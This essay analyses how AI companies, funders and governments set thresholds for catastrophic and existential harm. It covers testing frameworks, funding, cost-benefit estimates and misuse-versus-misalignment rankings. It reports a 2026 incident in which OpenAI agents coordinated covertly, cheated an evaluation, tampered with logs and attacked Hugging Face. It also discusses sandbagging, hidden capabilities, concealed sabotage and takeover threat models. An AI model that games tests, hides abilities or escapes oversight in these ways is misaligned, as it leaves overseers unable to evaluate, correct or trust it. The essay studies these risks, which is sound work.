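None of the three companies sets a separate threshold for existential harm. The usual justification is that any AI system capable of the greatest damage could also do moderate damage, so tests for moderate damage will catch it. In 2023 OpenAI described its tracked categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. Google DeepMind accepts a model that reaches none of its thresholds because it expects such a model to lack the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm.

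The argument is convincing for weapons. Designing a disease that could kill nearly everyone would be much harder than copying a known one, so a model that can't help with copying is very unlikely to be able to help with the design. By this reasoning, a threshold of 50 deaths is even safer than one of thousands, because models should reach it sooner, which leaves people more time to prepare.

But the reassurance ends once a model crosses the threshold, because the argument gives no reason to think that a model capable of moderate damage can't do worse. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI now has to rely on Astra's safeguards and behaviour rather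 than its limitations. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning, but it also ends the reassurance earlier because models cross it sooner.

The argument doesn't cover gradual harm. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires AI that is cheap and useful, but the AI doesn't have to be good at making weapons. A model that could never help anyone kill 50 people might still replace clerks, managers and officials. If millions of such systems left people without influence, the danger would come from how society used them, and no test of a single model would reveal it, even with the threshold lowered to five deaths.

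A system that conceals harm can probably do moderate damage, but people may not find out. Anthropic observes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. People who discover sabotage can often undo it, so the most dangerous sabotage is also the least likely to cause a moderate disaster first. The kind of AI adversary Yudkowsky and Soares fear would have good reason to avoid visible damage and do badly on tests until people could no longer stop it.

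Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model can do severe harm, including a 1% chance that it can cause an existential catastrophe. If a test detects 95% of dangerous models, whether their harm would be existential or less severe, a clean result lowers the chance of existential danger from 1% to about 0.06%. But suppose the models that could cause an existential catastrophe are also the best at hiding their abilities, and the test detects only 20% of those. A clean result then lowers the chance only to about 0.9%, so the company has learned almost nothing about the most serious risk.

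Companies can partly compensate by assuming the worst when they are unsure. OpenAI suggests responding to sandbagging with a cautious upper estimate of the model's real abilities. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra when it could not yet rule out the Critical level, weeks before concluding that the model had reached that level. This works well if the company knows it is uncertain, but if a model hid its abilities completely, the company would have no reason to be uncertain.

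### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises what he and two METR researchers found. About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together to find ways to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

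UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* reproduces part of METR's account, which reports more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack. At least one agent declined to take part, and an extract in a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* shows that it had judged another agent's uploads malicious.

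This was a minor incident in terms of deaths and property damage, far below any of the figures in the companies' definitions. But agents that were supposed to be isolated had organised themselves, attacked an outside company and tried to alter records that people would need to understand what had happened.

OpenAI's 2025 framework had already described the danger behind the Hugging Face breach, so a better definition of harm probably would not have prevented it. In the entry on cybersecurity, OpenAI warned that a model able to get past its sandboxes or monitors "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks", and it required safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal use of a model with high cyber ability. Yet Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the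 model that escaped. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's failure was in judging the model's abilities, which comes after defining the harm.

The breach also happened during an evaluation. Companies test models to find out which safeguards the models need, which assumes that companies can safely test a dangerous model before those safeguards are in place. The agents were also trying to cheat on the test. In this case cheating would have made them look more capable, which might at least have led to extra precautions, but a system that can raise its own score may also be able to lower it.

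OpenAI responded by moving its safeguards to an earlier stage. Constantin reports that new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to computing costs. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains its more capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the breach and the company's findings about Astra, which had not been involved in the breach, as signs of growing risk. It also said the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safeguards for research and internal use as well as for public release.

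The breach gives some support to the idea that smaller failures will come first. A serious weakness caused limited damage, people noticed, and the company changed its practices, much as Collier would expect if AI progresses gradually. The breach is also good evidence that AI agents can escape the limits people set for them. It is much weaker evidence that people will notice the next time, because these agents conspicuously exchanged tens of thousands of messages and attacked another company. A model that quietly altered its successor's training would have left much less to find, especially if nobody was monitoring it.

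METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigations would focus on what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

Independent investigators would need more access than they had in this case. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and a reader of the forum copy called the terms of access extremely restrictive. He suggested that the law might compel companies to submit to outside investigation after incidents above a set level of severity, by a body with powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Hugging Face breach would probably not have qualified if severity were measured in deaths or dollars.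 Legislators could instead use signs of lost control, such as whether a system got past its limits, how long people took to notice, and whether they could then stop it.

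## How does the line move money and political attention?

The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament gave donors a reason to favour work on nuclear risk if they wanted to prevent catastrophes, and work on AI risk if they wanted to prevent extinction. The biggest donors in this field give most of their money to work on AI risk, but their definitions of the harm seem to explain only a small part of that choice.

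### Three funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its grants page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, counts a risk as globally catastrophic if it could do people around the world "severe or even irreversible harm", and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. This definition covers harm on both sides of the upper line. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, which is copied on Longterm Wiki, is more specific and lists humanity's extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI among the "extreme risks".

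The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, the SFF aims to support the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. This goal is closer to Ord's idea of humanity's potential than to a count of deaths.

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* mainly supports projects that reduce "catastrophic risks from transformative AI". It replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The new name refers to a technology instead of what donors wanted to protect.

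The table's figures for Coefficient Giving come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Those for the SFF come from JuanGarcia's *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

| | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | SFF, 2025 | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Severe or irreversible global harm | Survival and flourishing of sentient life | Catastrophic risks from AI |
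| AI | $351 million | About $29 million | All grants |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | About $2.5 million | Only where it overlaps with AI |
| Nuclear and other risks | No dedicated nuclear fund | Under $3 million for all other causes | Only where they overlap with AI |

Funders' definitions of the harm they target don't fully explain how they split money between AI and other risks. The SFF, the funder whose target is closest to existential harm, gives AI about 12 times as much as biosecurity, compared with about 5 times at Coefficient Giving. But the Transformative AI Fund supports almost nothing except AI, although its stated target is only catastrophic harm. The SFF's split also reflects the views of one donor, Tallinn, who sets its priorities. These include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

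The growth in Coefficient Giving's budget is better evidence. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and by late summer 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. A definition can't explain a sixfold rise in two years. Coefficient Giving attributes the rise to signs that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and to a possible wave of new donations that organisations need time to prepare for. Biosecurity grants grew just as fast as AI grants between 2024 and 2025, from $30 million to $65 million, so the ratio between the two barely changed.

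Coefficient Giving also tries to ensure that an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of its areas, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Under that rule, even a very deadly danger can get little money if nobody has a promising project to spend it on. Grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million in 2025, partly because more capable AI had made safety experiments easier.

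The upper line may better explain the neglect of nuclear war. A war that killed billions would easily meet Coefficient Giving's definition, yet the organization focuses mainly on AI and bioengineering. Someone who cares most about permanent harm has a reason to pass over a danger that humanity would probably survive. Other possible reasons are that governments control the weapons and that experts disagree about which policies would make war less likely.

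Coefficient Giving's judgement matters a great deal here because, by the bulletin's rough estimates, it will supply more than half of the roughly $1.8 billion that the listed funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026.

### What governments would pay to save people alive today

Governments could spend far more than any foundation, and they already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on safety. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley (first posted in 2023 and since updated), applies that method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Shulman also advised Open Philanthropy, according to their 2024 working paper, so he was not a disinterested party, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

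In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they calculate a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

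Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that cut in four steps:

1. At least 5 in every 9 people would die in the catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
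2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

The package therefore passes the test even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, still more than the cost.

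| Input changed | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Risk falls by 0.05 points | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $945 billion | 2.4 |
| Each life valued at $11.8 million | $1.09 trillion | 2.7 |
| Catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | $117 billion | 0.3 |

The weakest input is the estimate of how much the package would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a huge number of possible worlds that match what we know about ours, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000, and they think the true figure is closer to 1 in 200. The package breaks even at about 1 in 1,600, so the 1 in 1,000 figure leaves only a small margin for error in a number nobody can measure.

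In the last row, the line drops from 5 billion deaths to the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity. To pass, the package must now cut the risk by about 0.34 points. It might well do so, because smaller disasters are more likely and the original calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing them. With a lower line, the case also depends less on guesses about events that have never happened, since there is a record of past pandemics to work from. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and assume that such pandemics happen about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

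At most $10 billion of the package's itemised costs, which total about $320 billion, would go to AI. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving alone would spend as much in ten years at its 2026 pace. Shulman and Thornley wrote that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risk from AI. They expected the first government money to bring large gains, though some of the easiest gains may no longer be available.

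### What the far future adds

Concern for future generations would justify much more spending. Shulman and Thornley think this is a problem for anyone advising a democracy, because voters would remove a government that treated the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly bad. Such a government might pay scientists not to develop slightly risky technologies, build sealed colonies of people trained to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures.

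They also argue that the extra spending would reduce existential risk only a little, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already fund the best measures, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. In one example, engineered pathogens pose a 1% existential risk. Safer research would halve it to 0.5%, and early detection would then halve it to 0.25%, removing only half as much risk as the first measure did. The argument is convincing for pandemics, where the measures are well understood, but less so for AI, because nobody knows whether $10 billion would buy most of the available safety or hardly any.

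With a fixed budget, moving to the upper line would shift money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Nuclear war makes up 28% of the sum of the three estimates that Shulman and Thornley use, but less than 1% if we replace the 5% with 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley expect the shift to have little effect on existential risk, since the best AI and pandemic measures would already have funding. They also note that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers.

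The main thing the ordinary test would miss is refuges from which survivors could rebuild, because they would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them with whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

### Insurers and hypothetical disasters

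The US government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, as part of the data the Treasury collects for its terrorism insurance programme. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For an AI-assisted cyberattack on banks, for example, insurers might estimate how many policyholders would claim and for how much.

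The exercise could give legislators a better basis for the $1 billion thresholds in state laws and help governments better estimate what a disaster would cost. But an estimate of the damage from an attack does not show how likely the attack is, and likelihood was the weakest part of Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

Insurers' estimates would also work much better below the upper line than above it, because they cover losses on property, businesses and lives that somebody has insured. A peaceful, permanent takeover might lead to no claims, and after extinction there would be nobody to pay. If officials then gave most of their attention to the disasters that insurers had priced, the worst outcomes could end up more neglected than before.

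### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A common reply was that such talk distracts people from what AI is already doing. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this complaint and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

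*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by four AI researchers (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) in the magazine *Noema*, gives the fullest version of the argument that focusing on extinction draws resources away from other harms. It argues that lawmaking, academic research and funding are all limited, so making extinction a global priority leaves less of them for surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and lost jobs. It adds that rules designed for one danger can get in the way of dealing with another. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help to prevent a rogue system, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

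Richards and colleagues think extinction by AI is very unlikely, though not impossible, and they don't want all research on existential risk to stop. They compare the argument for making it a priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs every other consideration, however improbable it is. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on vast numbers of future lives to outweigh a minute probability, but it doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley, who value each life at $7 million, count only Americans, and start from Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI.

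The distraction charge includes a claim about individuals that researchers can test experimentally. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact would be.

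The table shows how ratings changed among people who saw the existential headlines. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
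| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. The only result that suggests distraction, the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, disappeared in the larger third one. Every group in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

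This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because people can give every problem a high score on a rating scale. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, for example, extinction risk looked like a much higher priority when people judged it on its own than when they had to rank it against other issues. Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned with legislators, researchers and funders, who have to choose between problems.

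*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the institutional question as open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The evidence from funding is mixed. Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants for global health, farm animal welfare and AI in the same year, so at least one growing budget can fund all three. But its chief executive writes that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions". Settling the question would require estimating what legislators and donors would have done if nobody had warned about extinction.

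Some campaigners worry about the opposite, that warnings about extinction don't hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not led to sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. If the researchers are right, campaigners who want stricter rules have a practical reason to talk about present harms, even if they privately fear something else more.

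### A word that suits security officials

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned that debates about bias on one side and extinction on the other left too little attention for catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons, financial meltdowns and accidental military escalation.

Its definitions depend on how much a state can cope with. Local authorities can manage an emergency, and regional authorities can manage a disaster. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. For an official, these definitions have an advantage over a count of deaths because they indicate who would have to act.

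CNAS argues that catastrophic risk suits national security officials better than existential risk because it is less speculative and the AI abilities that could cause it are closer. It adds that many of the scenarios are new versions of dangers the government already plans for, so there are agencies, budgets and experts to deal with them. CNAS therefore asks officials, companies and journalists to keep "catastrophic" and "existential" apart.

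The argument about nearness has become stronger since June 2024. CNAS then thought that AI had not yet greatly changed the risk of catastrophe in any single area, and OpenAI has since released a model that meets its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. But familiarity is a poor guide to a danger's importance. A danger that would overwhelm every state is no particular agency's responsibility, so officials who work only on familiar threats could all reasonably leave it to someone else. The scale also has no obvious place for a government that uses AI to make its own rule permanent, because that government would be able to cope.

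### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought talk of human extinction back into politics. He wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two colleagues still at Anthropic supported him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

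Critics suspected a sales pitch, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon answered that he had left two months before his shares would have vested (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). He was not alone. In a July letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

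VandeHei and Allen changed their language when they addressed legislators directly in the same article, saying that AI's creators saw "potential catastrophic outcomes". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, behind a bill. The bill would let regulators demand safety tests and block any model that created a "catastrophic risk", with bioweapons and nuclear threats as examples. Cruz had recently fought to stop states from regulating AI and lost 99 to 1.

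The claim that the post caused the bill is the reporter's own, and the bill was not among the three major proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared in December. "Catastrophic risk" was also already the usual legal term, because California had adopted it a year earlier. The order of events fits the idea that talk of "extinction" attracts attention and talk of "catastrophic" risk leads to legislation, but it doesn't establish it. The change of wording does seem to have changed the subject, since Hubinger's main worry was that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence, which is a different problem from bioweapons.

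The Pentagon's reaction doesn't clearly support CNAS. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the fears as a "doom loop" and said that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms. But he also rejected predictions of 40% unemployment, so the word "extinction" can't have been his only objection. He might have dismissed a milder warning from the same people too, since he had helped lead failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its AI, after which the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain.

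Sebastian Benthall, who supports AI regulation, points out in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) that in many of these scenarios a virus or a nuclear weapon does the killing. He finds it odd that the warnings cause so much concern about AI and so little about epidemiology or disarmament. Shulman and Thornley's package largely fits his view, since more than 90% of its itemised costs are for defences against disease.

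Benthall also asks which outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction. One candidate is domination by AI systems that pursue their own survival, which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had warned about on the BBC. Vaccines and disarmament would do little against that. Benthall would study how people have resisted domination in the past, who would pay to run such systems, and how people could cut off their energy and components. Few public health or defence agencies would see this research as their job, so funding for it probably depends on somebody taking the upper line seriously.

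## Does the line decide whether misuse or misalignment comes first?

Vaccines could protect people from a disease that a terrorist designed with AI, but not from an AI system that took control of the world. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, might prevent the takeover but would do little to stop the terrorist. A common argument for choosing between them goes like this:

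1. Terrorists and other small groups will soon be able to use AI to kill very large numbers of people.
2. Humanity would recover from such an attack.
3. It is less certain that a misaligned AI system will ever be able to overpower humanity.
4. If one did, people might never regain control.
5. Someone who wants to prevent millions of deaths should therefore put misuse first, while someone who wants to prevent permanent losses should put misalignment first.

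### How the ranking reverses

The probabilities in this table are invented, and cover the next 25 years.

| | Chance of a disaster that kills a million people | Chance that such a disaster leads to permanent loss | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by small groups | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Misalignment | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |

If the line is at a million deaths, misuse comes first because it is more than three times as likely as misalignment to cross it. Moving the line to permanent loss reverses the order, because misalignment is 15 times as likely as misuse to cause that.

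At the higher line, misuse by small groups would rank above misalignment again if more than 15% of its disasters led to permanent loss, instead of 1%, or if fewer than 1 in 30 misalignment disasters did, instead of half. Both are large changes. A smaller change, counting a kind of misuse that the table leaves out, could also put misuse first. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a government or company uses AI to seize power and keeps it forever, perhaps with few deaths. Misuse of all kinds then has about a 2.1% chance of causing permanent loss, compared with 1.5% for misalignment.

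A smaller danger can also be the better one to work on. Suppose $100 million spent on biological defences would remove a fifth of the risk from small groups, while the same amount spent on alignment research would remove a hundredth of the risk from misalignment. With the table's figures, the biological defences would lower the chance of permanent loss by 0.02 percentage points and the alignment research by 0.015.

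### Which danger is likelier soon?

*Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk*, an older LessWrong post, gives the usual reason for expecting misuse first. A human attacker already has the motive and the plan, so the AI only has to provide the missing skill. AI that people can deliberately use to do serious harm should therefore arrive well before AI that could do serious harm through misalignment.

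*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, explains why that skill matters so much. Amodei writes that someone able to release a plague today is probably a trained biologist with a good career to lose, and that the people who most want to commit mass murder usually lack the ability. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, did not use a contagious disease. Amodei fears that AI could guide an ordinary person through making and releasing one over weeks or months, much as a support line helps someone fix a computer.

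The evidence that AI already does this is mixed. Amodei reports that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026) cites a test of practical virology on which an early version of GPT-5.5 outscored human specialists. It also cites a randomised laboratory trial in which AI seemed to help with particular tasks but had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

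The position of the lower line also affects which kind of misuse seems most urgent. Cyberattacks are already happening, and they might well come first if the line were $1 billion in damage, as in the American state laws. They rank much lower if the line is a million deaths. According to 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, even the most damaging cyberattack would come nowhere near causing extinction by itself, though it might give attackers access to nuclear or biological weapons.

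The third premise, that misalignment is less certain, is easy to confuse with the claim that it is less likely. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a misalignment disaster is either 0.1% or 20%, and finds both figures equally plausible. Their average estimate is about 10%, the same as the table's figure for misuse.

Much of the uncertainty is about what goals an AI system would have. The standard argument is that a capable system will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's objection that seizing extreme power may not serve most goals better than having a moderate amount, especially since trying to seize it has downsides. They reply that these downsides could be small for a system far more capable than people, and that extreme power would better serve many goals with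 no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure. The reply is convincing for goals of that kind, but it is still unclear whether developers will build systems that have them.

Amodei thinks people who make the standard argument about misalignment mistake a vague story about incentives for proof. He doubts that AI models have a single, coherent goal. But he still regards misalignment as a real risk, and worries that some of the models' strange behaviour could become persistent and destructive as they grow more capable.

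In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should treat resilience, a society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm, as the main defence against catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence could make things much worse. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to their giving low priority to risks they call "speculative", and to preparing for a danger only once it is immediate. The objection is strongest for permanent harm, because by the time the evidence was clear it might be too late to act.

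### Misuse that could be permanent

Humanity would probably recover from an engineered pandemic that resembled past ones, because isolated communities would survive. But NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that AI could help people design diseases that are deadlier or spread more easily than anything in nature.

Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Existing enzymes might be unable to break them down, so they could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. A group of scientists concluded in 2024 that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within "one to few decades". It is very uncertain whether the bacteria would be that dangerous, and Amodei thinks an AI system would have to be far more capable than those of early 2026 to help someone make them. The possibility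 still weakens the second premise, because being remote would do little to protect a community.

More importantly, the premise covers only small groups. Amodei writes that people should worry about powerful actors using AI to seize or keep power, "likely substantially more so" than about small groups. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. So he does not put biology first overall, although it scares him most among the risks from small groups.

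The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours has also given more attention to seizures of power. Qureshi (2025) notes in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* that 80,000 Hours' 2022 article on existential risk from AI made misaligned power-seeking the main concern. In June 2025, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. It suggested that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover, because so few people worked on power grabs. By July 2026, the list on the 80,000 Hours website began with loss of control, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. Catastrophic AI misuse was further down, among the emerging priorities.

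This ranking is consistent with drawing the line at permanent loss. Its top two items are both ways that most of humanity could lose control of its future, one mainly to AI systems and the other to a small group of people, so it isn't a ranking of misalignment over misuse.

If a takeover by people or by AI would last, it matters which rulers would be worse. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans towards thinking people would be. He argues that today's AI systems are kinder and more honest than people because developers reward them for it, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. Anyone who seized the whole world would probably also be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic. But he accepts that an AI takeover would suggest alignment had at least partly failed. He also expects developers to train future systems more on automated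 tasks that reward success, and less on being helpful and honest. This concern about training now looks more serious, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to cheat on a test.

### After a disaster that humanity survives

A misuse disaster could also raise the risk of existential catastrophe later, even if the disaster itself killed only a small fraction of humanity.

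One way is through war. If someone released an engineered disease, investigators might take months to trace it, and a government that blamed a rival might retaliate before they had finished. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at 1 in 3, and thinks such a war would be more likely to end in extinction if states had new weapons of mass destruction. It also cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, which found that an arms race can be destabilising before anyone deploys the new technology, because a state may act on the mere belief that its opponent has a new capability.

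A recoverable attack might also weaken the institutions that prevent dictatorship, and so help bring about a lasting autocratic regime. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. They expect governments that neglect resilience to take harsher and less effective action later. Amodei also warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead towards "an autocratic surveillance state".

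Finally, frightened governments might rush to use AI in their own defence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a future "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and authority to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. The playbook predicts that economic and strategic pressure will push society towards that state, and an attack would add to it.

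These effects could be large without reversing the ranking. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from all other causes is 5%, and a misuse disaster raises it to 8%. Adding those 3 points to the 1% in the table gives each misuse disaster about a 4% chance of leading to permanent loss. The risk from small groups then rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, still well below the 1.5% for misalignment. The disaster would have to raise later risk by 14 points for the two risks to be equal.

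A disaster could also make people more careful. Governments might then agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to slow the most dangerous research. We can't be sure which reaction would be stronger, so 3 points could be too high or too low.

Adding up the risks is also complicated because one catastrophe can belong in both rows of the table. For example, an attack could lead a government to hand its defences to a misaligned AI system, which then takes over. Grey and Segerie note that misuse can enable misalignment in this way. In that case, preventing either the attack or the misalignment would prevent the takeover.

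### Misalignment that people can repair

Some misalignment failures would be temporary, although early writing on AI safety sometimes implied that all would be permanent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says the foundational literature treated loss of control mainly as a threshold. People either controlled a sufficiently capable system or did not, and not controlling it was an existential risk. More recent work treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Even a chatbot getting around one of its safety rules is technically a small loss of control.

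*The Loss of Control Playbook* calls the mildest failures "deviation". These cause some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. The next category is bounded loss of control, in which people can still contain the system, though perhaps only with great difficulty and expense. The Hugging Face breach was presumably a deviation. A system that disrupted power grids for weeks before engineers isolated it might be an example of bounded loss of control.

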